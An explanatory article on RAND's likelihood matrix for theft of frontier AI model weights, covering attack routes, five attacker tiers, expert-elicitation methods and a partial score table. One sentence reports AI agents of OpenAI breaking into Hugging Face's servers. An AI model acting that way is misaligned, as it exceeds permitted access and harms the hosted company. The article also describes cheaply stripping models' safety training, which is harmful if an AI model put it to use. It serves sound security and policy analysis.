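# Ranking the ways to attack a frontier AI lab by what each attacker can do

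## What is ranked: the target, the routes and the five attacker tiers

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are among the most valuable things it owns. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab. Security teams at the labs, and the policymakers who deal with them, therefore need to judge how a thief might get the weights and which routes deserve attention first. One tool for this is a likelihood matrix, a table with a row for each attack route and a column for each kind of attacker. Each cell holds a score for the chance that the attacker succeeds by that route.

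*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), contains the best-known matrix. Its rows are 38 routes and its columns are five tiers of attacker, from a lone amateur to the top-priority operation of a major state. The tiers matter as much as the routes, because a route that is hopeless for one attacker can be routine for another. RAND's announcement of the study (2024) gives the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that a lab uses to train and run its models. An amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of success, while the most capable states might have a more than 80 percent chance.

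### Why anyone would steal weights

A frontier model's weights are the product of enormous computing power, a very large body of data and considerable expertise. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the cost of training but still needs hardware to run the model. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, but may be able to infer that from the weights.

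The lab also loses control over how the model is used. When a model runs on the lab's own servers, the lab can watch what people do with it and cut them off, but it can't do that with a copy on someone else's hardware. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic found people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported the accounts.

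The stolen copy's own safeguards do not help much either. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, but a thief is in the same technical position as a downloader. In one of the experiments collected in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples are enough to strip a model's safeguards within minutes.

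*The Open-Weight Paradox* uses this evidence differently, to argue that closed weights don't guarantee that safeguards hold. Researchers made the same kind of attack work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the service that lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). This is a fair argument against treating secrecy as sufficient protection, but it does less to show that theft is harmless. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that removing safeguards is far cheaper once the weights are out, and irreversible. A lab can shut down a fine-tuning service the same day, but it can't recall weights that have been copied.

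How much a thief gains also depends on what is available for free. CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models in some categories. If that is right, stealing the best closed model gains a thief only its advantage over the best free one, and that advantage is smaller for some tasks than for others. RAND excludes published models from its study because guarding one copy of a public file is pointless.

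Attackers may also want to steal algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's method to these. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train any. Frontier weights also run to terabytes, so copying them is slow and at least in principle noticeable, while an insight can leak in a conversation at a party. A ranking of routes to one is therefore a poor guide to the other, and the ranking discussed here is for weights.

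### What is on record

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no confirmed case to calibrate the ranking against. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed.

RAND counts at least one leak, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time got out irreversibly. The first is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered in early 2023 to researchers who applied for it. A copy was circulating online within about a week. The second is a model from the French company Mistral that surfaced in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed it on an employee of a customer with early access. The copies seem to have come from people the companies had given access to, and nobody has shown that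 either case involved a break-in. That is probably why RAND counts leaks of frontier models while the other source finds no thefts.

The lack of known cases offers little reassurance, because it is weak evidence about the amateur end of the table and almost no evidence about the state end. RAND points out that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. A lab would probably find out if a criminal stole its weights, since criminals tend to want money, but it might not find out if an intelligence service did.

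Reports from later in 2026 do not fill the gap. In the most relevant incident, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News describes a hack of Hugging Face's servers and mentions no theft of a lab's weights.

There is so little direct evidence that anyone who builds a matrix has to use evidence from elsewhere. RAND looked for real attacks on other kinds of digital systems and asked which techniques would also work against a lab.

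### Routes and chains

An attack vector, or route, is one distinct technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND counts exploiting a software flaw as a success if it opens a way towards the weights, even when the intruder still needs other techniques to reach them. It does not count a flaw that only lets the intruder run code on a random company device with no useful permissions.

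RAND listed a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that are not public. On the basis of such testimony, RAND included a small number of advanced techniques that only some states use, and readers cannot check them. RAND left out attacks that do other kinds of harm to an AI system, such as poisoning its training data, because they are less likely to form part of a theft.

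RAND sorts the 38 vectors into nine categories. The cases below come from its appendix, except those in the last two rows, which are illustrative.

| Category (number of vectors) | One vector | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Exploiting flaws for which a patch exists | The SamSam ransomware of 2015–2018 used flaws identified in 2010–2012, on systems that nobody had updated |
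| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering | An intruder got into Uber in 2022 with deceptive messages tailored to their targets |
| Undermining the access control system itself (4) | Access to secret material that a protocol relies on | In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, produced false certificates and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
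| Bypassing the primary security system altogether (3) | Additional, less secure copies of sensitive data | A thief took the laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had copies of personal data on 17.5 million people |
| AI-specific attack vectors (5) | Model extraction, i.e. working out weights from a model's answers | Researchers recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access |
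| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Digital access to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection | Over 15 years, 17 families of malware reached such networks on USB devices |
| Unauthorised physical access to systems (7) | Direct physical access | Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders at a bank in London |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Vendors with access to information | An attacker robs a contractor that holds the lab's confidential data |
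| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | An employee copies files for money |

The number of vectors in a category is a poor guide to its importance, or to where to spend money. Physical access has seven vectors, one of which is a military takeover. Social engineering has only one, which covers everything from mass phishing emails to a campaign aimed at one executive.

The categories also overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who kept all nine in their follow-up, explain that some group vectors by target, some by method and some by the access an attacker needs first. For example, a malicious package in a machine-learning library is listed under the AI-specific vectors, although it is also a supply-chain attack. RAND files the breach of the retailer Target under stolen credentials, although the attackers came in through a heating and air-conditioning contractor. The overlap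 does little harm as long as the vectors themselves stay distinct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues included a vector in their own list of 44 only if it called for security measures that no other vector called for and security professionals could tell it apart from the rest.

Real attackers combine several vectors into an attack chain, the sequence that leads from first entry to the removal of the weights. The steps can be ordinary, as they were in the breach of LastPass, a company that stores its customers' passwords. The attacker exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A patch had existed for more than two years, but the employee had not installed it. The attacker used the flaw to plant software that records keystrokes, captured the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive company material. RAND lists this breach under two vectors, the unpatched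 flaw and the widening of illegitimate access.

So each row in the matrix describes a single step in an operation. The security term "kill chain" covers everything an attacker does during an operation, and RAND's vectors are a subset of it. RAND concedes that scoring vectors in isolation misses an attacker's ability to combine them creatively. The LastPass attack arguably depended entirely on that ability, since neither step was remarkable by itself.

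### The five tiers

RAND calls its attacker tiers operational capacity categories, or OC1 to OC5. Each has an upper limit on people, time and money, and a description of what the attackers start with. The last column of the table below, which is not from RAND, multiplies people by time. It counts "several" as four of the given unit, "years" as four years, and each year as 250 working days or 50 working weeks.

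| Tier | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget up to | What they start with | Rough person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | 0.02 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal tools, no access | 0.08 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with access and far fewer resources | 3 |
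| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | 100 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | 4,000 |

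The steps between tiers are very unequal. Labour grows about fivefold from OC1 to OC2 and 30 to 40 times at each later step. Reading "several" as three or as six changes each figure by half at most and leaves this pattern intact. The budget grows tenfold, a hundredfold, tenfold and a hundredfold over the four steps. A table with five evenly spaced columns hides these differences. An amateur and a lone professional have fairly similar resources, whereas an operation with 30 people and $3 million is well above OC3's ceiling and still far below OC4's.

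The dollar figures are a decent guide to the lower tiers but are misleading for OC4. OC3 has about $300,000 per person-year, while OC4 has only $100,000, which would barely pay an experienced specialist, let alone buy anything. The OC4 budget therefore cannot be the full cost of the operation. The state has already paid for most of what the team uses. RAND gives a related warning about cost estimates in general. It notes that a flaw in a web browser can be priced at $500,000, but that one more attack costs much less for an attacker that routinely develops and reuses such tools.

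OC5's budget of $1 billion over four years, or $250 million a year, seems realistic for the most capable states. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, apparently per year, so one OC5 operation would take roughly a third to two thirds of that. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and could afford a few. These figures fit RAND's description of the tier as a "handful" of operations that are the top priorities of the most capable states.

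The tiers classify operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one tier. RAND puts a capable hacker group in OC2 when it runs untargeted or low-priority attacks. The top cyber states can each mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and occasionally an OC5 operation. To choose a column for country X, one therefore also has to ask how much it wants this particular model.

### Other ways to draw the tiers

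RAND knowingly simplified by combining attackers' funding, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and prior access into a single scale. The study describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum and advises readers to find the tier that best fits their case and adjust from there.

Older schemes rate attackers differently. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published six tiers in 2013. It also used a single scale, but ranked attackers by what they can do with software flaws. Attackers in the lowest tiers exploit flaws that others have found, those in the middle tiers discover new flaws, and those in the top tiers can create flaws, for instance by tampering with products before the customer gets them. SP 800-30, the risk-assessment guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead has assessors rate an adversary's capability, intent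 and targeting on separate scales, each from very low to very high.

In a likelihood matrix, defining a tier by the ability to discover new flaws, as the Board does, fills in that tier's cell for undiscovered flaws before anyone has looked at evidence. RAND defines its tiers mostly by resources, so whether ten professionals with $1 million can find such a flaw remains an open question. RAND doesn't fully separate tiers from capabilities, since OC4's definition includes intercepting communications, which largely settles the row on wiretaps. But its separation is much cleaner than the Board's, and it seems the right choice for a table meant to show what each attacker can do.

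NIST's approach raises the harder problem of intent. A ransomware crew may be able to steal weights but have no idea what to do with them. RAND's definitions leave out motive, but motive still affects the scores, because the experts had to consider whether the attacker would be willing to use a given route when that was necessary to steal weights. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses RAND's tiers to describe criminals and states their intent explicitly, on a separate line. Two of its attackers have the same resources, one to three people at roughly OC2, but one wants to extort money over private data and the other wants to sell stolen credentials.

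Work on other dangers tends to rate people on several scales. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sets RAND's tiers beside a scheme for the misuse of AI in biology from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. That scheme separates individuals from groups, then rates their abilities in AI research, in training and customising models, and in biological research. A single scale would hide the difference between a skilled biologist who cannot program and a programmer with no laboratory experience, who are dangerous in different ways. Stealing a file is a narrower job than misusing AI in biology, and money and staff can substitute for one another across more of it.

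The single scale is also practical because people can cite it. AI developers now refer to RAND's security levels in their published safety frameworks, and each level is defined by the attacker tier with the same number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that promises protection "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". It also notes that RAND defines the attacker in numbers but does not define "likely" in the promise that a system can likely thwart that attacker. Profiles along four or five dimensions would describe attackers better, but it is hard to imagine a company committing to one in a sentence.

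### Each tier contains the ones below it

Two of RAND's design decisions affect how to read every cell. The first is that the tiers are monotonic, meaning that each by definition includes the capacities of all the tiers below. An OC4 operation, for example, can do anything an OC2 operation can. The chance of success should therefore stay level or rise from left to right along a row. This provides a quick check on any finished matrix, because if the chance falls anywhere in a row, that row contains a mistake or an unstated assumption.

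The rule holds better for capacity than for willingness, which the scores also include. Large institutions have more to lose. Lapsus$, a loosely organised group with teenagers among its members, used targeted deception and hijacked phone numbers to get sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung. An intelligence agency could certainly do the same, but it is less clear that it would accept as much attention and risk of exposure. A matrix built on the assumption that it would may overstate the higher tiers' chances on the cruder routes.

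### Syndicates and insiders share a tier

The second decision is odd because it puts two very different attackers in OC3: the ten-person criminal syndicate and the insider, a person with legitimate access who misuses it. The syndicate has money, tools and experience but no access to the lab, while the insider has access but may have no budget or hacking skill. RAND admits that OC3 is more diverse than the other tiers. It groups the two because defending robustly against each takes a comparable investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap.

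That reason concerns defenders, while the rest of the scheme describes attackers. Grouping the two threats makes sense for a company planning a budget, since one level of spending roughly covers both, but it makes less sense for ranking routes. RAND's score for an OC3 cell reflects whichever member of the tier is best at that attack, so the column combines the syndicate's tools with the employee's access pass, and no actual attacker has both unless the syndicate recruits the employee. The OC3 column is therefore an upper bound for a purely external gang or a disgruntled employee acting alone. Anyone building a new matrix would probably do better to split the column in two, even if the numbering became less neat.

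If the grouping puts insiders in OC3, the monotonic rule also puts them in OC4 and OC5. A state operation then counts as having an insider even if it hasn't recruited one yet. That assumption is plausible for a service with a year and 100 people, since RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired, but it is only implicit in the definitions.

### Placing three attackers

A hobbyist who spends a few evenings trying published tools against a lab's website clearly belongs in OC1, the tier for one person with several days, less than $1,000 and no access. RAND names hobbyist hackers as typical of the tier. A far more experienced hacker who launches the same attack on thousands of companies at once also belongs in OC1, because hardly any of the effort goes into attacking the lab.

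A ransomware group usually belongs in OC3. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a syndicate at that level in RAND's terms, as about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and lists ransomware among the intents. To count as OC3, the group must have chosen the lab and decided to spend months on it. If it is only checking the lab for an easy way in, as one of many companies on its list, the operation is OC2. The small suppliers who sell stolen credentials to such groups are also OC2. A group that lives on ransoms might prefer to lock the lab's files and demand payment rather than steal terabytes of weights.

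The disgruntled researcher is the least intuitive case in the scheme. By headcount, time and money, this is an OC1 attacker, one person with perhaps a weekend to spend. RAND places the researcher in OC3 because of access alone, and its own example of an insider is a senior member of the research team. Once the researcher has left and the accounts are closed, he or she is a single outsider with unusually good knowledge of the lab, somewhere around OC1 or OC2 as a threat to the weights. The researcher still has the know-how, however, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as a separate route to algorithmic insights.

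## How expert scores are collected

A matrix of 38 routes and five tiers has 190 cells to fill, and there are no confirmed thefts of weights to count. RAND therefore relied on expert opinion. Its feasibility scores run from 1, for a chance of success of up to 20 percent, to 5, for more than 80 percent, and each score covers a band of 20 percentage points. A score summarizes what some people thought about one particular question. It is not a measurement, and it is easy to misuse without knowing the question.

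### The 32 interviewees

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior information security staff and six in other senior roles. Four were independent AI experts who had formerly worked at frontier AI organisations. Six were government information security specialists working on national security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

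The panel knew a lot about how labs work but less about some of the attack routes. It had only two insider-threat specialists, which is few for a matrix with five rows on human intelligence, especially as insiders matter for many other rows too. No group of specialists covered the seven rows on physical access, though some of the government experts may well have known the subject. The lab employees also had a stake in the result, because the scores fed into recommendations for their employers. It is hard to guess which way this pushed their scores, since a head of security may want a bigger budget and a head of research may dread the restrictions.

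The first interviews were open conversations. RAND asked experts which attack routes labs should worry about, which ones people underrated and whether there were public examples. The wording varied, and interviewers skipped questions that didn't suit the expert. They also asked for reactions to controversial routes that earlier interviewees had raised, and for other people to interview. This method works well for listing routes, where the main danger is missing one, but less well for scoring them, because experts who recommend one another are likely to share assumptions.

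### From first estimates to a "center of mass"

Experts first gave estimates on the five-point scale. In later rounds, RAND showed them the tentative scores and asked what they would change. RAND then held in-person workshops, where the experts could argue with each other and comment again.

Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. If each of the 32 experts had commented on ten vectors, the average vector would have received comments from about eight experts, and obscure ones from fewer. RAND does not report how many experts commented on each score.

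Asking busy experts to look for mistakes in tentative scores saves time, but it makes silence hard to interpret. An expert who doesn't comment on the wiretap score may agree with it or may know nothing about wiretaps. Showing tentative scores can also bias the answers, because people who see a 3 before forming their own view tend to end up near 3, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Each published score is RAND's estimate of what it calls the conceptual "center of mass" of the experts' opinions. RAND could not calculate a mean because some experts gave ranges or answered in words. Two analysts with the same notes could therefore reasonably arrive at different scores. The scores also hide disagreement. If half the experts say 1 and half say 5, the published score is 3, which none of them believes, and it looks the same as a 3 on which everyone agreed.

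RAND's one firm rule was to disregard claims that existing evidence directly disputed, such as the claim that a route is infeasible for a tier when several attackers in that tier have used it. This works well when an expert says "never", but less well when an expert gives a score of 1, which allows for a success rate of up to 20 percent. If criminals tried a route 50 times and succeeded five times, there would be five cases on record and the right score would still be 1. Calculating the rate also requires counting the failures, which rarely become public.

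The rule can also raise scores but will seldom lower them, because a known case can show that a score of "impossible" is too low, while hardly any kind of case can show that a score is too high. This may be less of a problem than it sounds, since RAND argues that its assessments could well underestimate the threat. For instance, capable states probably have methods that the experts have never heard of.

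### What exactly RAND asked

RAND gave the experts a written definition of success, which is the most important part of the procedure. The definition contains several conditions, and changing any of them would change the scores. The last column of the table uses invented numbers to illustrate the size of this effect.

| Condition | What RAND specified | A different condition | What would happen to the score |
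|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | A single operation from the tier | Ten independent operations | It rises. With a 10 percent chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent, so a 1 becomes a 4 |
| Target | An average tech company at SL1, with only widely available security | A lab at SL3, the level meant to stop syndicates and insiders | It falls, most of all on the routes that the extra measures address |
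| Special defences | If a route exists to beat a particular defence, the target has that defence | A target without the defence | The attacker no longer needs the route, so the cell loses its meaning |
| Success | The attack directly helps the attacker to steal the weights | The attacker leaves with the weights | It falls. A 70 percent chance for this step and 50 percent for the rest gives 35 percent, so a 4 becomes a 2 |
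| Attacker | The member of the tier most capable of this attack | A typical member | It falls, especially in OC3, which mixes insiders with outside gangs |
| Willingness | The attacker would go ahead if that were necessary to steal weights | Ability alone | It rises, especially for violent or conspicuous routes |
| Date | Feasibility at the time of the study | Feasibility some years later | It could move either way |

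The scores assume a target at SL1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels, and readers probably overlook this condition more often than any other. SL1 includes multifactor authentication, access logs and commercial security software, but it does not require a company to keep its weights off employees' laptops (required from SL2) or to run an insider-threat programme (required from SL3). The scores for bribery therefore describe a company without an insider-threat programme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers might already have the measures required at the lower levels. Many of the scores would be too high for such a developer.

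The condition about special defences makes it harder to compare rows. An expert scoring the row on air-gapped networks had to imagine a company with an air gap, while an expert scoring phishing imagined an ordinary company, so the two scores do not quite apply to the same victim. This is tolerable when reading along a row to see which attackers can use a route, but it is a real weakness when reading down a column to find an attacker's best options.

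Each estimate also combines three judgements: that the weakness exists at the target, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to. Suppose an expert puts the first at 80 percent, the second at 70 percent given the first, and the third at 50 percent given the other two. The combined chance is 28 percent, which is a score of 2, although no part is below 50 percent. People are bad at multiplying probabilities in their heads, and few experts know all three parts equally well. A lab's security chief knows the most about the weaknesses in its systems, while a former intelligence officer knows more about what a foreign service would risk. Anyone who builds a new matrix should probably ask for the three numbers separately, at least in the rows that matter most.

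The phrase "when necessary" also means that a route can get a high score even if attackers rarely use it. A state that would bribe an engineer as a last resort gets full credit for that willingness, even if a deceptive email would have been enough.

RAND is not entirely consistent about which attacker a score describes. The definition refers to the most capable actor in each tier, but a note under the matrix refers to a "single arbitrary actor". If an insider had a 70 percent chance of copying a file and an outside gang had a 10 percent chance, the OC3 cell would be a 4 under the definition but could be a 1 under the note, if one picked the gang. The definition is the better guide, because RAND gave it to the experts while they were scoring.

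### Where the experts agreed and where they did not

Experts' opinions varied relatively little on the digital categories, which cover unauthorised code, stolen credentials and ways of undermining or bypassing access controls. They varied a great deal on human intelligence, physical access, supply-chain attacks and unusual access to networks. RAND notes especially strong disagreement on two vectors, side-channel attacks (which infer information from physical traces such as a device's electromagnetic emissions) and direct access at scale to zero-days (flaws that the vendor does not yet know about). The second vector is a large exception to the general pattern because it belongs to a digital category.

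Experts also agreed much more about tiers OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The matrix is therefore least reliable on what a state can do through people, buildings and suppliers, which is where a lab worried about foreign intelligence services would look first.

For the AI-specific routes, such as working out weights from a model's answers, most experts agreed that nobody really knew. They also broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they differed a lot on human intelligence. Experts can agree that a threat deserves serious effort and still disagree about whether a given attacker's chance is 30 or 70 percent.

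Agreement among experts is only modest evidence that a score is right. Companies and journalists have documented many digital break-ins by criminals, so the experts who score those cells have largely learned from the same incidents. If the public record is skewed, they will make the same mistakes. Less has been published about state operations, and the people who know the most about them often can't discuss them.

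RAND observes that some senior people in the field have never come across certain attack tools, or assume that they can't work, particularly the tools of well-resourced states. This can distort any kind of average. Suppose that six members of a panel know from experience that a technique works nine times out of ten, and the other 26 put it at one in ten. The average is 25 percent, which gives a score of 2, when the right score is 5. People who have spent a career on an exotic technique may also overrate it. Either way, the score in a contested cell depends heavily on who was on the panel.

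Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found something similar two years later. Some of their experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the cost. Most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The experts disagreed about defences rather than attackers' chances, but their disagreement suggests that the split over physical routes reflects experts' professional backgrounds. A panel with three more former intelligence officers might well have produced a different matrix.

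### The 2026 study and its yes-or-no ratings

The follow-up study of algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, kept the five tiers but collected opinions differently. Of the twenty experts who took part, ten came to a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed without attending. The panel included four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence attacks and three in hardware security, but only one specialist in supply-chain attacks.

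Two weeks before the workshop, participants received definitions and a worksheet on which to rate attack routes and defences. This was better than asking them to correct a draft, because they had to commit to a view before they heard the discussion. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The researchers then compared how feasible the experts thought the attacks were with how well the experts thought the defences would work, and used the gaps to adjust the recommended security levels.

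The ratings are hard to interpret because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the scale in two ways. In the methods chapter, experts rate each route as feasible or not, and the researchers aggregate the answers and convert them to a five-point scale. In the chapter on attack vectors, experts rate each route from 1 to 5. Most likely the experts answered yes or no and the researchers calculated the five-point scores, but the conversion rule isn't in either chapter or in the methods appendix. The study refers readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation, the practice of dividing up secrets so that few people know all of them. It contains no scores, so readers cannot check the main findings against them.

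The share of experts who call a route feasible is not its chance of success, whether or not the researchers converted that share directly into a score, with 0 to 20 percent becoming a 1 and so on. Two invented routes can illustrate the difference, assuming that an expert says "feasible" whenever he or she thinks the chance of success is above 25 percent.

- All 20 experts think that route A works 30 percent of the time. All 20 say yes, so the route gets a 5.
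- Six experts think that route B works 95 percent of the time, and 14 think it works 20 percent of the time. Six say yes, so the route gets a 2.

The average estimate is 30 percent for route A and 42.5 percent for route B. On the 2024 scale, A would get a 2 and B a 3, so the vote puts the two routes in the wrong order. A vote measures how many experts think the chance of success is above some threshold, so it can't distinguish a route just above the threshold from one that nearly always works. If nobody has defined "feasible", each expert also uses a different threshold. Scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable cell by cell, even though both use five points and the same tiers.

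Experts judged several routes feasible for every tier, including the lone amateurs of OC1. These routes include social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and attacks through the software supply chain. According to the study, they work mainly because of human and process failures at the target, so the attacker doesn't need much skill. The experts did not judge compromising the hardware supply chain feasible for every tier, because it takes physical access or relationships with manufacturers that an amateur lacks.

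The finding on social engineering probably carries over to weights. Amateurs already score a 3 on that row of the 2024 matrix, and deceptive messages work in much the same way whatever the attacker wants. The finding on software supply chains may also carry over, because AI developers depend on a lot of open-source code and an amateur can try to slip a malicious package into it. But the panel had only one supply-chain specialist, so its scores are weak evidence of who can do this successfully.

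Human intelligence was the experts' top concern. Participants rated such threats as highly feasible at every tier, whereas the 2024 matrix gives an amateur a 1 on all five human intelligence routes. The most likely explanation is that an insight, unlike a file of weights, can leak in conversation. The main risk the study identifies here is that employees let something slip at conferences or social events, where amateurs can talk to them too. The different rating scale and the three human intelligence specialists on the panel may also have contributed to the difference. For ranking routes to weights, the finding is a reason to look harder at insiders, but it does not justify raising the amateur's score for bribery.

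### What a more structured method would add

Researchers in other fields have spent decades developing ways to get usable numbers from experts. One of the oldest is the Delphi method, which RAND's *science and technology* page lists among the methods its research produced. In a typical Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. The 2024 procedure also had repeated rounds, but it didn't use separate, anonymous answers or show experts a summary of the group's answers. Experts met face to face, and many reacted to draft scores in a few rows without scoring the whole table.

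The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a more recent, related method that Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed in Australia. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives an answer, usually with a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses them with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and experts are not pressed to agree. Each expert then answers again in private, and the organisers combine these second answers using a formula they chose beforehand.

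For a likelihood matrix, discussion would help most in the cells where experts disagree. When two experts give 10 percent and 80 percent for the same route, they can discover by talking that one was imagining a lab with guards and the other an ordinary office. If their scores still differ after they agree on the building, they disagree about the attackers, and the organisers can publish the scores as a range.

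Roger Cooke's method, sometimes called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can estimate well. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true answer nine times out of ten. The method then scores how well the true answers to the calibration questions fit the stated ranges.

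Suppose there are ten calibration questions. One expert's ranges miss the true answer once, and the other nine true answers fall about evenly above and below the expert's medians. This expert's calibration score is about 0.7, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by luck. Another expert's ranges miss six times, three times on each side, for a score of about 0.002. Cooke's method multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how informative the ranges are, so that experts can't do well just by giving absurdly wide ones. The second expert would still have almost no influence on the result, regardless of how famous they were or how confident they seemed in the workshop.

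Using this method on the matrix would require rephrasing the cells. Experts could estimate, with a range, how many of 100 comparable operations by an OC3 attacker would succeed. The calibration questions could use unpublished company data, such as the share of staff who entered a password in last month's phishing test or the number of days it took to install an urgent patch.

Each expert gives three numbers per cell, a median and the two ends of a range, or 570 for the full matrix. At three minutes a cell, one round would take each expert nine and a half hours, before any discussion. A sensible compromise would be to use the full procedure for perhaps 20 or 30 cells and fill in the rest more quickly. Those cells would be ones that experts disagree about or that an expensive security measure depends on.

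Good calibration questions are easy to find for phishing and unpatched software, where experts already agree fairly well, but scarce for state operations, where weighting could help most, because the answers are secret. Phishing questions may not fill the gap, since an expert who estimates phishing rates well may have no special insight into a foreign intelligence service. An organiser with access to classified records could write suitable questions, and old operations that have since become public might serve as a substitute. Researchers also still disagree about how much performance weights improve on a simple average when tested on new questions.

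RAND used the scores mainly to decide at which security level a defence should first appear. For that, it only had to know whether a score was above 1, meaning a chance above 20 percent, and a rough consensus can usually settle that. The 2024 procedure is too loose if others want to multiply the scores, rank them or treat the difference between a 3 and a 4 as established, and the 2026 procedure is even looser.

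### Spotting a badly run elicitation

The organisers should be able to give anyone who receives the finished matrix the exact question they asked, each expert's first and last answers with the names removed, and the rule for combining the answers. Without these records, a reader can't tell whether the experts agreed or gave up arguing.

Some change between experts' first and last answers is healthy, because people learn from each other. But if all the answers move towards those of the most senior person in the workshop, the group has probably deferred to rank. The San Francisco workshop used the Chatham House rule, which stops participants from telling outsiders who said what. The rule encourages people to speak freely, but it doesn't reduce deference, since everyone in the room still knows who is talking.

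It also helps to recalculate the scores with each profession left out in turn. If removing the intelligence veterans turns a 4 into a 2, that cell should show a range and explain who believes what. An organiser can also ask the same question twice, once as the chance of success and once as the chance of failure. An expert whose two answers don't add up to roughly 100 percent was guessing or misread the question, and if many experts fail this check on the same cell, the question is flawed.

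## What the 2024 matrix says, tier by tier

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) gives each of the 38 routes in RAND's matrix one score per attacker tier. The table below shows twelve rows. A 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80 percent.

| Route | OC1: amateur | OC2: lone professional | OC3: syndicate or insider | OC4: standard state operation | OC5: top-priority state operation |
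|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported flaws without a full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Widening illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ML supply-chain compromise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
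| Outside code built into the lab's codebase | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors that can see the lab's data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

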